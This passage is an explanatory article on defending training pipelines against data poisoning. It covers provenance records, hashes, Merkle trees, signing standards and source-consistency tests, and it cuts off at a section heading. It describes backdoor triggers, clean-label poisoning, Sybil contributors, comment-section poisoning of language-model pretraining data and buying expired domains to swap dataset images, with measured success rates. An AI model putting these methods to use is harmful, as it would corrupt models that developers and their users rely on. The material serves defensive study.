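# Checking where training data comes from: provenance records and source-consistency tests against poisoning

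## What does a pipeline with many data contributors look like, and where can poison enter?

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker adds or alters training data to change how the trained machine-learning model behaves. The attack is possible because few organisations produce all of their own training data. They buy it from vendors, copy it from web pages, pay crowd workers to write or label it, and gather it from sensors and users of their products. A source, or contributor, is any party or channel that supplies data and that the organisation can tell apart from the others. Many defences examine the data item by item. With source checks, an organisation also considers where an item came from, whether it agrees with what other contributors sent, and whether that contributor's data makes the model worse.

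Organisations rely on outsiders largely because of cost. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) point out in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* that collecting and labelling everything in a controlled setting takes more time and money than many organisations have. Vetting what outsiders send is also expensive, and Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) say in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme, that it is impractical for any single organisation to fully vet the public datasets and third-party models that AI developers use.

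Suppose a company wants a road-sign classifier, a model that names the sign in a photograph. Ten suppliers send it labelled photographs. Nine are honest, but Supplier 7 is malicious, and the company does not know it.

### From supplier to trained model

Before a photograph of a stop sign reaches the company, its supplier controls what is in the frame, how the image is edited, and often how it is labeled. A supplier can also pass on poison unknowingly, after buying pictures from somebody else or losing control of a camera. The company's ingestion software then fetches and stores the data. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) describes how a vendor can change its cleaning procedure, and how the change enters the dataset unnoticed unless the ingestion software recorded the state of the source at the time. A new retry setting in that software can also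 shift the mix of data, even when no source has changed. Records made at collection tend to omit whatever lies upstream of the supplier. The company records "supplier 7" but not the camera that took the picture or the firm that sold it to supplier 7.

Contributors are harder to trace in web data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied public comment sections, where strangers can add text to a page that somebody else owns. When software extracts the page's plain text, it puts the article and comments in one document. A dataset that records only the page's address identifies the site but not the commenter, who could be the one adding the poison.

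Next, someone labels the photograph or checks the label that came with it. An annotator can spoil an honest supplier's picture by labeling a stop sign as a speed limit sign. The item therefore has two contributors, and a dataset with a single "source" column records only one of them. Companies that fine-tune language models (train an existing model further on a smaller set of examples) have the same difficulty with written instructions and answers. According to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), they typically depend on crowd workers or open-source communities for these and struggle to vet the submissions.

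Merging puts ten folders into one. Anyone with write access to the combined store can then change any supplier's pictures, and the suppliers' names are lost unless somebody added a column for them. Removing duplicates can also lose names. If suppliers 3 and 7 sent the same photograph, the software keeps one copy and, in a simple pipeline, only one of the two suppliers' names.

Filtering drops items that look broken or worthless, such as blurred pictures or pages full of repeated lines. The company controls the filters, though an attacker may be able to try out publicly released ones beforehand. Graf and colleagues estimated how much poison such filters stop in text pipelines. They simulated the attack on pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, without posting anything on live sites. They found comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 pages, and text extraction preserved 71.9% of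 the comments they inserted. Rule-based filters then passed 28.8% of the affected pages, a language filter passed 40.4% of those, and a quality filter passed 47.1% of the remainder, leaving about 5.5% of the affected pages. Across all stages, a comment aimed at a random page had roughly a 0.13% chance of reaching the training set.

That is small but not negligible, given that Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open training corpus. The losses also had little to do with the poison. Pages with ordinary comments survived filtering 7.2% of the time, not much more often than pages with poisoned comments, and removing duplicates made no difference. Automated adverts also let outsiders put text on other people's pages, but they proved useless to an attacker because their content does not appear in the text that crawlers extract. Unless the company keeps a log, filtering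 also erases the record of which suppliers sent the rejected documents, which is a clue to poisoning.

Training turns the photographs into weights, the numbers that determine the model's output. If the company hires another firm for this step, that firm can tamper with the data or the model itself. After training, nobody can tell just by inspecting the weights which supplier taught the model what, and *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists that question among the field's research gaps. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that two runs of the same procedure on the same machines produce different weights, so repeating the training does not recover a lost record of the model's origins either.

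Further training on clean data weakens the effect of poison but doesn't reliably remove it. Graf and colleagues trained small language models on text containing a small amount of material that favoured one company over a competitor, then fine-tuned them on clean examples. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the bias, while one with 709 million kept under 15%.

The cycle repeats when cars that use the classifier send back new photographs and drivers' corrections, and the company retrains on them. Every driver is now a contributor, and the company may know nothing about them beyond an account number. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, gives an example of poisoning through retraining in industrial plants, where software that detects cyberattacks needs regular retraining because the plant's signals drift. An attacker can imitate faulty sensors during retraining and teach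 the detector to overlook a real attack later. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and partner agencies, calls for fresh verification each time new data or user feedback enters a model. Models' own output can also become training data. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey* warns that if this happens without a record of the output's origin, errors and the traces of an attack can reinforce themselves.

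### What the attacker wants

Data is often bad by accident, for example because a supplier's camera was out of focus. Poisoning is deliberate, and researchers commonly classify it by the attacker's goal.

An attacker may want the model to fail at everything, an attack NIST calls availability poisoning. Supplier 7 could attempt this by mislabelling its signs in bulk. The attacker may have to poison a large share of the training set, and the company will usually notice because accuracy on ordinary test photographs drops. A campaign called Poison Fountain has this aim. Futurism reported in January 2026 that its organisers want AI companies' web crawlers to collect faulty data that would damage the models trained on it. The campaign's effect, if any, is unknown.

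Targeted poisoning causes specific errors while leaving overall accuracy unchanged. Supplier 7 wants the model to classify one particular stop sign, at one junction, as a speed limit sign and to classify every other sign correctly. A test set of ordinary photographs is unlikely to include the targeted sign. Cinà and colleagues describe a commercial example in which a company floods mailboxes with spam that mentions a rival's name, until the spam filter learns to discard the rival's genuine promotions. NIST describes targeted attacks as "notoriously challenging to defend against".

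A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Cinà and colleagues describe the best-known demonstration, in which researchers poisoned a traffic-sign classifier so that it read a stop sign as a speed limit whenever the sign carried a yellow sticker. The attacker need not choose the victim in advance, because the sticker works on any stop sign, but somebody has to put the sticker there. Reese and colleagues stress that a backdoored model behaves normally without the trigger, so it passes ordinary tests that do not include it.

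In clean-label poisoning, every label looks correct, so a person checking supplier 7's photographs would not find a stop sign labelled "speed limit". Supplier 7 instead sends correctly labelled pictures of speed-limit signs with faint changes to the pixels. These changes make the model treat the pictures as similar to the stop sign that the attacker is targeting, and training on them causes the model to misclassify that stop sign. According to Cinà and colleagues, this method works only if the company fine-tunes an existing model and leaves the part that extracts visual features unchanged. Clean-label backdoors also typically need more poisoned examples than backdoors with false labels. NIST nevertheless regards the clean-label setting as realistic, because attackers often have no control over labels. For instance, anyone can submit a file to a malware-analysis service, but the service assigns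 the label.

### What the attacker controls

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning research, treats the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability as separate assumptions. The separation is useful because defenders can assume that the attacker knows a lot and still limit what the attacker can do, as source checks require. They may suppose, for example, that supplier 7 knows the company's training method and has data much like everyone else's. *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, a 2017 IBM Research paper by Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, lets the attacker change both the content and the labels of poisoned data, but assumes that the attacker cannot compromise every source because doing so would cost too much.

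Many methods need a stronger assumption, called an honest majority, that an attacker controls fewer than half of the sources. Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020) worked out what this assumption makes possible in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*. They start from older results about a single dataset. If an attacker can corrupt any fraction α of the examples in a two-class task, no learning method can get its error below 2α more than half of the time, however large the dataset is. With a tenth of the photographs corrupt, that limit is 20%.

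Keeping the sources apart removes the floor. Let N sources each supply m examples, let k of them be honest, with k more than half of N, and let α now be the corrupt fraction of sources, (N − k)/N. Write s(n) for the largest gap one should expect, for any model in the chosen class, between its error on n honest examples and its true error. Leaving aside the terms for statistical confidence, Konstantinov and colleagues prove that some learning method does worse than the best possible model by at most

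2·s(km) + 6α·s(m).

For the road-sign company this is 2·s(9m) + 0.6·s(m). Both terms shrink towards zero as each supplier sends more photographs, whatever supplier 7 does. Adding suppliers who each send only a few photographs does not necessarily help. The same paper contains a proof that the common shortcut of merging all the data and then applying a robust training method cannot give this guarantee. A company that drops the supplier column during merging therefore loses information the defence needs. The theorem requires every honest supplier to photograph the same population of signs. Real suppliers will not quite do this, because they work in different towns with different cameras.

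An attacker can also fake a majority with Sybil accounts, which appear independent but belong to one party. If supplier 7 registers nine more times under other names, the company sees nineteen suppliers, ten of them malicious, and the honest suppliers are no longer a majority. This takes little effort where joining is free. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) observes that a small number of Reddit accounts or Android devices is enough to get data into models trained on such sources, and Graf and colleagues model their attacker on a botmaster who runs many automated accounts. Assuming that most accounts are honest is therefore reasonable only if opening an account costs money or requires proof of identity.

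### Three questions to put to the data

Inspecting content alone can miss most of the poison. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a test in which researchers hid 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 benign ones and ran several filters over them, including detectors of unusual text and a language model used as a judge. Most configurations caught none of the poisoned examples. The best still missed most of them, with an F1 score of 0.378 out of 1. F1 combines the share of poison caught with the share of flagged examples that were actually poisoned.

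Checking by source requires a provenance record for each item, showing who supplied it, when, and what has happened to it since. Baracaldo and colleagues call all the data that shares one value in that record a segment, and give device, user account, location and firmware version as possible values. A segment need not match a single source. If an attacker exploited a fault in one version of camera firmware, the poisoned pictures may come from several suppliers, and dividing the data by firmware would put them in one segment instead of spreading them across suppliers. Some checks also need a trusted set, a small body of data that the company has verified and compares other data against, such as a thousand photographs that its own staff took and labelled.

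Provenance records, backed by digital signatures and cryptographic hashes (short fingerprints that change if any bit of a file changes), can show the company that a photograph came from supplier 7 in March and that nobody has edited it since. If supplier 7 poisoned the photograph before sending it, it still passes these checks, because the file is exactly what supplier 7 sent. The NSA similarly warns that signed metadata alone does not let anyone determine whether content is true.

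The company can check whether datasets match each other. Comparing individual records can reveal the same sign under different labels, while comparing statistical distributions can reveal a supplier whose stop signs carry yellow stickers far more often than anyone else's. A source-consistency test compares one supplier's data with what the company would expect based on the other nine suppliers or the trusted set. A mismatch can have an innocent cause, since supplier 7, for example, may be the only one that works in the snow.

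To find out whether supplier 7's photographs harm the model, the company trains the classifier once with them and once without them, then compares the two models on the trusted set. Baracaldo and colleagues remove a whole segment at a time. The combined effect of many poisoned items is easier to see than the effect of one, and testing ten suppliers takes far fewer retraining runs than testing a million photographs one by one.

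## What does a provenance record prove about the data?

A provenance record for a dataset usually starts with a fingerprint of each file. Suppose supplier 3 sends the road-sign company four photographs, A, B, C and D, and the company wants to check later whether anyone has changed them. The supplier's software computes a cryptographic hash, or digest, of each file. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a 256-bit digest for a file of any size. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) describes a system for checking datasets and models as they load, and names two properties that such a function needs. It must be hard to find two inputs with the same digest, and hard to work back from a digest to an input that produces it. In practice, an attacker cannot swap photograph C for another picture and keep C's digest.

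A matching digest proves that the company has the same bytes as whoever computed the digest. It doesn't prove who computed it or whether the photograph was clean at the time. If the digest is on the same web page as the file, an attacker who can replace one can probably replace both. Stokes, England and Kane (2021), in *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*, wrote that training data rarely came with more than an MD5 hash on a website. Researchers can produce MD5 collisions on demand.

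A mismatch also shows only that the file changed, not whether the change was malicious. Saving a photograph again at slightly lower quality changes its digest as thoroughly as adding a yellow sticker to the sign in it.

### Four files and one root

Supplier 3 could send four digests along with the four photographs, but a supplier with a million photographs would prefer to publish one value for the whole set. To build a Merkle tree, which provides this value, the software hashes neighbouring digests together in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one value, the root, remains.

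Real digests are too long to follow by eye, so the example below uses three-digit numbers and a rule that anyone can check by hand. The rule combines a left digest L with a right digest R by taking the last three digits of 3L + 7R. It would be useless for security, because anyone could find other numbers that give the same result. After supplier 3 publishes the root, somebody edits photograph C.

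| Value | Original files | After the edit to C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 412 | 412 |
| B | 087 | 087 |
| C | 655 | 918 |
| D | 230 | 230 |
| A and B combined | 845 | 845 |
| C and D combined | 575 | 364 |
| Root | 560 | 083 |

The company rebuilds the tree from the files it received and gets 083 where the supplier published 560, so it knows that something has changed. If it also has the original tree's inner values, it can find the altered file by comparing the two trees from the root down. The C–D pair doesn't match, but D does, so the altered file is C. In a tree of a million files, this search takes about twenty steps.

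The root also fixes which files belong to the set and in what order. Adding a fifth photograph changes it, and so does swapping A and B. But you can't tell from the root whether supplier 3 left out any photographs before building the tree. And if C already contained poison at that point, 560 is still the correct root for the poisoned dataset.

Training software shuffles the examples and mixes suppliers together in every batch, which makes each supplier's data harder to check. Sentry handles this with lattice hashing, in which the digest of a set is the sum of its items' digests, wrapping round to zero at a fixed limit. Addition gives the same total in any order, so the software can keep a running total for each supplier as the mixed batches load, then compare it with the total that the supplier signed. Each photograph must keep its supplier's name throughout, and careless merging loses that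 column. Gan and Ghodsi timed the method on 50,000 small images. With batches of 32, the checks took 13% of the time needed to load and prepare the data, against 41% for a conventional version running on the main processor. Going from one supplier to 128 made the checks 15% slower.

The totals are complete only after every batch has gone through, so on a first pass the company would discover an altered photograph only after the model had trained on it. The changes a digest can reveal also depend on what goes into it. Gan and Ghodsi compute an image's digest from its pixels, so it would stay the same if an intruder relabeled a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Stokes and colleagues hash the labels as well, which would reveal the change.

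### Who signed it, and when

So far the company knows that its files match a root, but not whose root it is. Supplier 3 therefore signs the root with a private key, a secret number that only the supplier should have. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature matches the root. If somebody edits a photograph, the root changes and the old signature no longer matches it.

A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed this exact root. That person could be supplier 3, a disgruntled employee or a thief. To connect the key to a name, the company needs a certificate, whose reliability depends on who issued it. A certificate authority checks identity to some standard, whereas a self-signed certificate contains only the signer's own claim. Supplier 7's signature would be valid even if the photographs it signed were poisoned.

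*Taming the Wild West of ML*, from the software-signing project Sigstore, describes a way to sign models without long-lived private keys, which are troublesome to protect. The developer or automated training job first proves its identity through an existing login service. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a certificate tied to that identity, valid just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a transparency log, a list that anyone can inspect. Users can check the signature long after the certificate expires, because the log shows that the model was signed while the certificate was valid.

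Such a log is typically also a Merkle tree, and the operator can only add entries to it. Anyone who saved an earlier root can check that the operator has not rewritten the entries beneath it. A log entry is better evidence of when a record was signed than a date inside the record, because an attacker may control the signer's clock, as Stokes and colleagues point out. They suggest relying instead on a ledger that preserves the order of publication or on an outside time-stamping authority.

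Either one proves only that the record existed by a certain time. If Supplier 7 photographed a sign in June, wrote "March" in the record and logged it in July, the log would show only that the record existed by July. A log also doesn't stop a rogue employee from signing something in the company's name, but it makes the signature visible, which helps if someone at the company is checking for unauthorised signatures.

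### Linking inputs to outputs

When the company crops supplier 3's photographs, every digest changes, so the supplier's signature no longer covers the files the company will train on. Resizing, merging and filtering cause the same problem.

The remedy is to write a new record at every step. Each record lists the digests of the inputs, the operation, and the digests of the outputs, and whoever ran the step signs it. The records form a lineage graph, which the company can follow backwards from the trained model through the merged dataset to ten suppliers. In *Atlas*, a prototype from Intel researchers (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), each record also contains the hash of its inputs' records. The paper calls the result a provenance chain. Nobody can replace an early record without breaking every later one. The chain also establishes the order of the records without a clock, because software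 cannot include the hash of a record that doesn't exist yet.

The link itself is weaker evidence, because it proves only that somebody signed a statement such as "I cropped these four files and got those four files". An operator could slip a poisoned picture into the output and sign the same statement. The company can check a simple operation like cropping by repeating it and comparing digests, but it can't check training this way because two runs of the same procedure give different weights.

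*Atlas* tries to use evidence from hardware in place of the operator's word. Each step runs inside a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of a processor that can produce a signed statement of which software ran in it. In the prototype, which fine-tuned two language models, this added less than 8% to training time. Spoczynski and colleagues acknowledge that supporting such statements on graphics processors, where most training happens, is difficult, and their design relies on trusting the service that holds the reference digests. They also consider attacks by dishonest producers, who might leave an input out of the record. Recording inside the pipeline should expose an input left undeclared there, but it can't expose what supplier 7 did on its own computer before the first record began. If approved software runs correctly on poisoned photographs, it will produce a poisoned dataset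 whose record shows nothing wrong.

### Microsoft's design of 2021

Stokes, England and Kane, all at Microsoft Research, combined most of these parts in VAMP, a system for training data. They adapted it from an earlier Microsoft system for authenticating news photographs and video. Project Origin, an alliance of Microsoft, the BBC, the Canadian broadcaster CBC and the *New York Times*, was using that earlier system against faked media.

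In VAMP, the creator of a dataset writes a manifest, a small file containing an identifier, digests of the data and labels, and pointers to the manifests of any datasets it came from. The creator signs the manifest and uploads it to a service, which enters it or its hash in a ledger and returns a receipt. Before training, the developer checks the signatures and digests of the data and the training software. After training, the developer makes a manifest for the model, with pointers to everything that went into the model.

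Much of the paper concerns practical obstacles that later systems also faced. A photograph's file can hold a manifest, but inserting one into a text dataset may break the code that reads it, so VAMP can store the manifest as a separate file. Models also train on minibatches, small groups of examples whose size developers often choose by trial and error. Verifying each minibatch as it loads requires computing digests for every size they might choose.

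The title refers to preventing poisoning, and Stokes and colleagues contrast their method with statistical detectors, which raise false alarms and miss some attacks. This comparison overstates what cryptography can do, because detectors look for poison from any source, while VAMP finds only changes made after the creator signed the manifest. The design works well against the threats the paper names, which are insiders and people intercepting data in transit, provided that its assumptions hold. The 2021 version assumes that the service, the ledger, the certificate authorities and every computer's operating system are secure. Stokes and colleagues conclude that if all the digests check out, "the system's integrity is assured", but this is true only in the narrow sense that nothing has changed since signing. VAMP would not detect photographs that a supplier poisoned before signing them.

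### What the newer systems cover

Stokes and colleagues ended their Microsoft paper by offering their requirements to the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). C2PA's standard lets cameras and editing software attach a signed manifest, called a Content Credential, to a picture or other file. Its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* cites the paper and explains how to apply the standard to training data. A dataset in a single file gets one credential. A dataset of many files gets a top-level credential that lists them with their digests, and individual photographs may also have their own credentials. The guidance includes a worked example with training, test and evaluation sets, but each set contains only one video.

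For the road-sign company, the record can begin inside the camera, which would fill part of the gap before the supplier handles the picture. It would not help against a supplier who sticks a yellow square on a real stop sign and photographs it, because the credential would correctly describe an unedited photograph. Trust in the record depends on who signed it. Under C2PA's guiding principles, the specification should not judge whether provenance data is "good" or "bad", only whether it is well formed, tied to the file and free from tampering.

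Parts of the chain can also depend on the signer's word. Many pictures have no credential when an editor adds them to a larger work. For these, C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026) lets the signer of the new work declare whether the ingredient came from an AI model. Software may use the same kind of declaration when it prunes or summarises a branch of the history. A company that verifies the final signature confirms who made the declaration but must still decide whether to believe it. Coverage of text is also recent, as manifests for plain text documents were added in version 2.3 of the standard, dated January 2026.

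*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), with a list of files, a digest for each and one signature over the whole list. The format accepts any type of key, from certificates issued within a company to Sigstore's short-lived ones, so users can't tell from the presence of a signature alone how well anyone checked the signer's identity. The list can include datasets as well as model weights, but it doesn't record their lineage. In June 2025, the developers still considered information about training data sources future work.

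Adoption has centred on models. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that since March 2025 the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue. Users can confirm that a model is NVIDIA's and that nobody has altered it, but the signature alone doesn't tell them what data NVIDIA trained it on. Sigstore described datasets as a planned extension when it released version 1.0 of its model-signing tool, and a July 2025 SciPy talk, *From Model to Trust*, presented a way to apply the OpenSSF method to datasets. A more ambitious proposal, a 2026 individual draft that Sharif submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, would create an unbroken signed chain from training data to each model output. The draft is not a standard, and Sharif notes that no production system does this yet. Sharif also notes that the common formats for bills of materials, which list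 a product's components, record a model's lineage without any cryptographic check.

Developers also don't always use the signing features available to them. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) measured signatures on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, and on three software registries. In 2023, developers signed about 1,240 of the 2.02 million changes to the Hugging Face models in the study, and only 296 of those signatures were valid. These figures predate OpenSSF's format and leave out datasets, so they are only a baseline.

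Maven Central, a registry of Java software, requires signatures, and developers had signed 97.1% of its files. The three registries without this requirement all stayed below 2%. Only 72.9% of Maven Central's signatures were valid, but over 99% of the failures came from problems with public keys, such as expired or missing ones, rather than from altered files. A data company that made signing compulsory might see something similar. It would need to avoid treating every failed check as an attack, and to avoid ignoring failed checks after many false alarms.

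### How accurate ordinary dataset records are

Most dataset records are description pages that somebody typed, with no cryptography involved. Some organisations set rules for these pages. The AI Alliance, for example, asks contributors to list every dataset that theirs draws on and requires each one to meet its provenance standards. Elsewhere, the fields are often blank or wrong.

The best-known evidence comes from an audit by the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of lawyers and machine-learning researchers. In *The Data Provenance Initiative*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2023) traced the source, creators and licence of each of the 1,858 datasets in 44 widely used collections of text for fine-tuning language models. For the licences, annotators gathered everything that the dataset's creators and the hosting sites had stated, looked for a licence that applied specifically to the data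 and not to the accompanying code, and classified the permitted use as commercial, non-commercial, academic only or unspecified. Where a dataset had several licences, they used the strictest. The researchers then compared their findings with the entries on three sites.

| Site | No licence given | Same category as the audit | Too permissive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 72% | 43% | 29% |
| Hugging Face | 69% | 35% | 27% |
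| Papers with Code | 70% | 54% | 16% |

The audit itself found no licence for about 31% of the datasets, so over half of the blanks on the sites were avoidable. Filled-in fields were often wrong too. Hugging Face listed a licence for 569 of the datasets, and by the audit's counts only 260 of those entries (46%) were in the right category. Longpre and colleagues think the overly permissive entries arose mostly because contributors mistakenly applied the licence of a repository's code to the data.

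Two features of the audit affect how reliable these numbers are. The auditors treated OpenAI's terms of use, which made up 12.3% of the licences they recorded, as a ban on commercial use, though they acknowledge that it is disputed whether the ban applies to people who did not generate the data themselves. Treating the terms differently would reduce the number of errors. The "too permissive" column also includes datasets that have a restrictive licence but for which the site listed no licence.

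Licences have little to do with poisoning directly, but they are a useful test of provenance records because a wrong licence can lead to a lawsuit, which gives people a reason to get it right. If the licence field is so often blank or wrong, a company should be wary of relying on the source field, which fewer people have reason to check. Signing wouldn't have corrected any of these errors, because a signature shows only who published a page, not whether the licence on it is right.

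### How lineage gets lost

The audit also shows that information about a dataset's origins is gradually lost as people repackage it. The Flan Collection combines 450 datasets, many of which took their text from other sources. Researchers who use a collection tend to cite the collection rather than its sources. Longpre and colleagues found that after a few rounds of repackaging, the original sources are often lost or little known. Their volunteers had to go through about 500 academic papers by hand to recover them, and undisclosed web pages still accounted for 7% of the sources.

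Some of the audited collections contain the same datasets and examples. A company checking for poison might get two such collections from different suppliers and take their agreement as evidence that the data is clean, even though both copied the same poisoned text from an upstream source.

Remixing tends to leave some passages intact, and a company can find exact copies by comparing digests. Translation leaves no passages to match, so the digest of the French version of an English answer gives no hint of where it came from. The only link to the original is the translator's record, if the translator made one. Yet poison that lies in the meaning of a text, such as a preference for one company's products over a competitor's, can pass through translation unchanged.

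For media, C2PA partly solves this problem with looser links called soft bindings. One type is a fingerprint computed from features of the content, which can match near-duplicates. Another is an invisible watermark that points to the original manifest. Software may be able to use either one to recover the record of a photograph after someone has stripped out its manifest. But these fingerprints aren't statistically unique, so a match suggests but doesn't prove that two files have the same origin. A fingerprint designed to find near-copies is also unlikely to connect a text with its translation.

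Text rewritten by a language model is even harder to trace. Suppose a firm feeds three web pages to a model and asks for one answer to use as a training example. The firm can record the pages, the prompt and the name of the model, and C2PA's 2026 paper describes how to list prompts and reference images as inputs to a generated file. This record doesn't show which page a given sentence came from, or whether it came from any of them. The model may have drawn on its own training data, and if that data is secret, the lineage graph stops at the model's name. This was already common in 2023. Among the audited datasets that barred commercial use, 45.5% consisted of model-generated text, much of it from OpenAI's models.

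## What goes wrong when a dataset is a list of web addresses or a snapshot of a wiki?

Some public datasets record where every item came from but don't include the items. LAION-5B, a collection for training image models, consists of five billion web addresses, each paired with a caption. The pictures would fill several hundred terabytes, and distributing copies can raise copyright and privacy problems, so anyone training on them must download them from the original websites. Other datasets include their content, but as a snapshot of a site that people keep editing, such as Wikipedia. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker with little money could poison either kind.

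### When the picture behind an address changes

Suppose the road-sign company supplements the photographs from its ten suppliers with pictures from a public list of web addresses. In 2021 the list's maintainer found a picture of a stop sign at one address and recorded the address with the caption "stop sign". The company downloads the picture from that address in 2023. If somebody replaced the picture between those dates, the company trains on one that the maintainer never saw. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning.

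The researchers studied an attack that is easier than breaking into websites to replace pictures. When someone stops paying for a domain name, anyone can register it and decide what every old address under it returns. The new owner can't change the captions, which are in the published list, but controls the pictures at those addresses in every later download.

To measure how much of each dataset was exposed, Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets in May and August 2022, each time from two data centres. They counted a domain as expired if none of the four lookups found a record of it, and as buyable if a registrar also had it for sale. They left out names that speculators already held. The table covers seven of the ten datasets, and the figures in its last two columns are minimums.

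| Dataset | Released | Images on expired domains | Images an attacker could control for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en (part of LAION-5B) | 2022 | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 3.70% | 0.17% | 3 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 7 |
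| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 15 |

At July 2023 prices, an attacker could have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images, for less than $60 a year. Older datasets tend to be more exposed because more of their domains have lapsed, but new ones are vulnerable too. On the day COYO-700M was released, an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of it for under $1,000, because collecting it had taken nearly a year and some of the earliest domains had expired by then.

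A purchase affects only people who download the dataset afterwards, so the researchers also measured how often that happens. For each dataset, they bought six expired domains, set them to return a "not found" error, and logged the requests from August 2022. They received about 15 million requests a month, some from ordinary visitors and general web crawlers. To exclude these, they counted a download only if a single IP address requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on the six domains and at least half of its requests were for those images. More than 800 downloads passed this test, and an attacker who owned the domains could have affected all of them. The true number is probably higher, because the test misses anyone who split a download across several machines or fetched only part of a dataset. People mostly use the billion-image collections through smaller datasets drawn from them.

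To see whether this much control could change a model, Carlini and colleagues replaced images in their own copy of LAION-400M and used it to train a CLIP model, which learns to match pictures with text. They wanted the model to put a chosen picture in the wrong object category, and a safety filter built on the model to mark a harmless picture as "not safe for work". They couldn't change the captions, so they picked images whose captions already suited the goal, on domains costing at most $1,000 in total. With 1,000 replaced images per target, or 0.00025% of the dataset, they succeeded for 60% of the targets for the first goal and over 90% for the second. Both percentages are rough because they tried only ten targets for each goal and trained a single model. They also used copies of one picture for each target, so a company could have caught the attack by looking for identical pictures on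 unrelated domains, but a real attacker would not have to use identical copies.

The researchers found no evidence that anyone had carried out this attack in practice. They searched for domains that had changed hands since a dataset's release and had begun to return different images. For Conceptual Captions 3M, they had the original images to compare against. Among domains with more than ten images, they found one that met both conditions, and its owner was a speculator who answered every request with an advert. Using exact hashes, they found two more candidates, but both domains still belonged to their original owners, who had let the registration lapse for a while and had saved the images in a new form.

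The researchers' search of LAION-400M was weaker because they had only numerical summaries of the images, not the original files. By August 2022, about 183 million of the 408 million images no longer closely matched their summaries. At least one image had changed on 4.2 million of the 5.6 million domains. The researchers looked at a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and saw nothing malicious. A sample of that size could easily have missed an attacker who replaced a few pictures on a small domain.

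### Checking downloads against a list of hashes

The obvious remedy is to list a cryptographic hash of each picture next to its address. The company's download software can then discard any picture that doesn't match its hash, even if the domain has changed owners.

Reviewers for the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy objected that the paper's attack works only on datasets that lack hashes, a standard protection. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the previous decade lacked them. Two smaller, older datasets, PubFig and FaceScrub, had hashes, but few people benefited because only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset checked them.

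LAION had also published hashes, but those in its early files for LAION-5B covered only each entry's address and caption, not the image. An attacker who takes over a domain can replace the image without changing either one, so the hash would still match after the attack.

Checking images against stored hashes stops split-view poisoning, but it also rejects many harmless images. Carlini and colleagues had a copy of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions 3M downloaded in 2018, and in 2023 they fetched the same addresses again. They found 2.9 million images still online, but only 1.1 million had the same hash. The other 1.8 million had changed in some way, perhaps only in size or file format. A company that enforced the hashes would lose 62% of the images it could still download. The search for attacks on this dataset had found none, so nearly all of that loss would come from false alarms.

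A perceptual hash is a looser fingerprint that can match near-duplicates, so a resized photo of a stop sign keeps the same value or a very similar one. COYO-700M includes hashes of this type. They can distinguish a resized photograph from a speculator's advert, but they aren't reliable against someone trying to fool them. Researchers have shown how to alter a picture until it has the perceptual hash they want, which nobody can do in practice with SHA-256. Perceptual hashes also ignore small changes to pixels by design, and clean-label poisoning relies on such changes.

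The protection also depends on when somebody computes the hashes. If the maintainer computes them during collection, they cover the whole period in which domains can lapse. But when somebody adds hashes to an old dataset from a later download, every picture that an attacker has already replaced gets a valid hash.

Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers of all ten datasets, and six now come with SHA-256 hashes of the images: Conceptual Captions 3M and 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also added a checking option to img2dataset, the download tool that apparently accounted for about three quarters of the requests they logged. Users still have to choose this protection. LAION-400M's maintainers made its hashes optional because, according to the researchers, many people would rather have an accurate model than a secure one. MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and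 OBELISC came out after the first version of the paper, without hashes.

Even with hashes, the company has to trust the maintainer, who could publish a bad list or give different lists to different people. Carlini and colleagues suggest entering each address, caption and hash in a public log, similar to the transparency logs for certificates. Downloaders could confirm that they all had the same list, and outsiders could check it for wrong captions and expired domains.

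### A short-lived edit in a permanent snapshot

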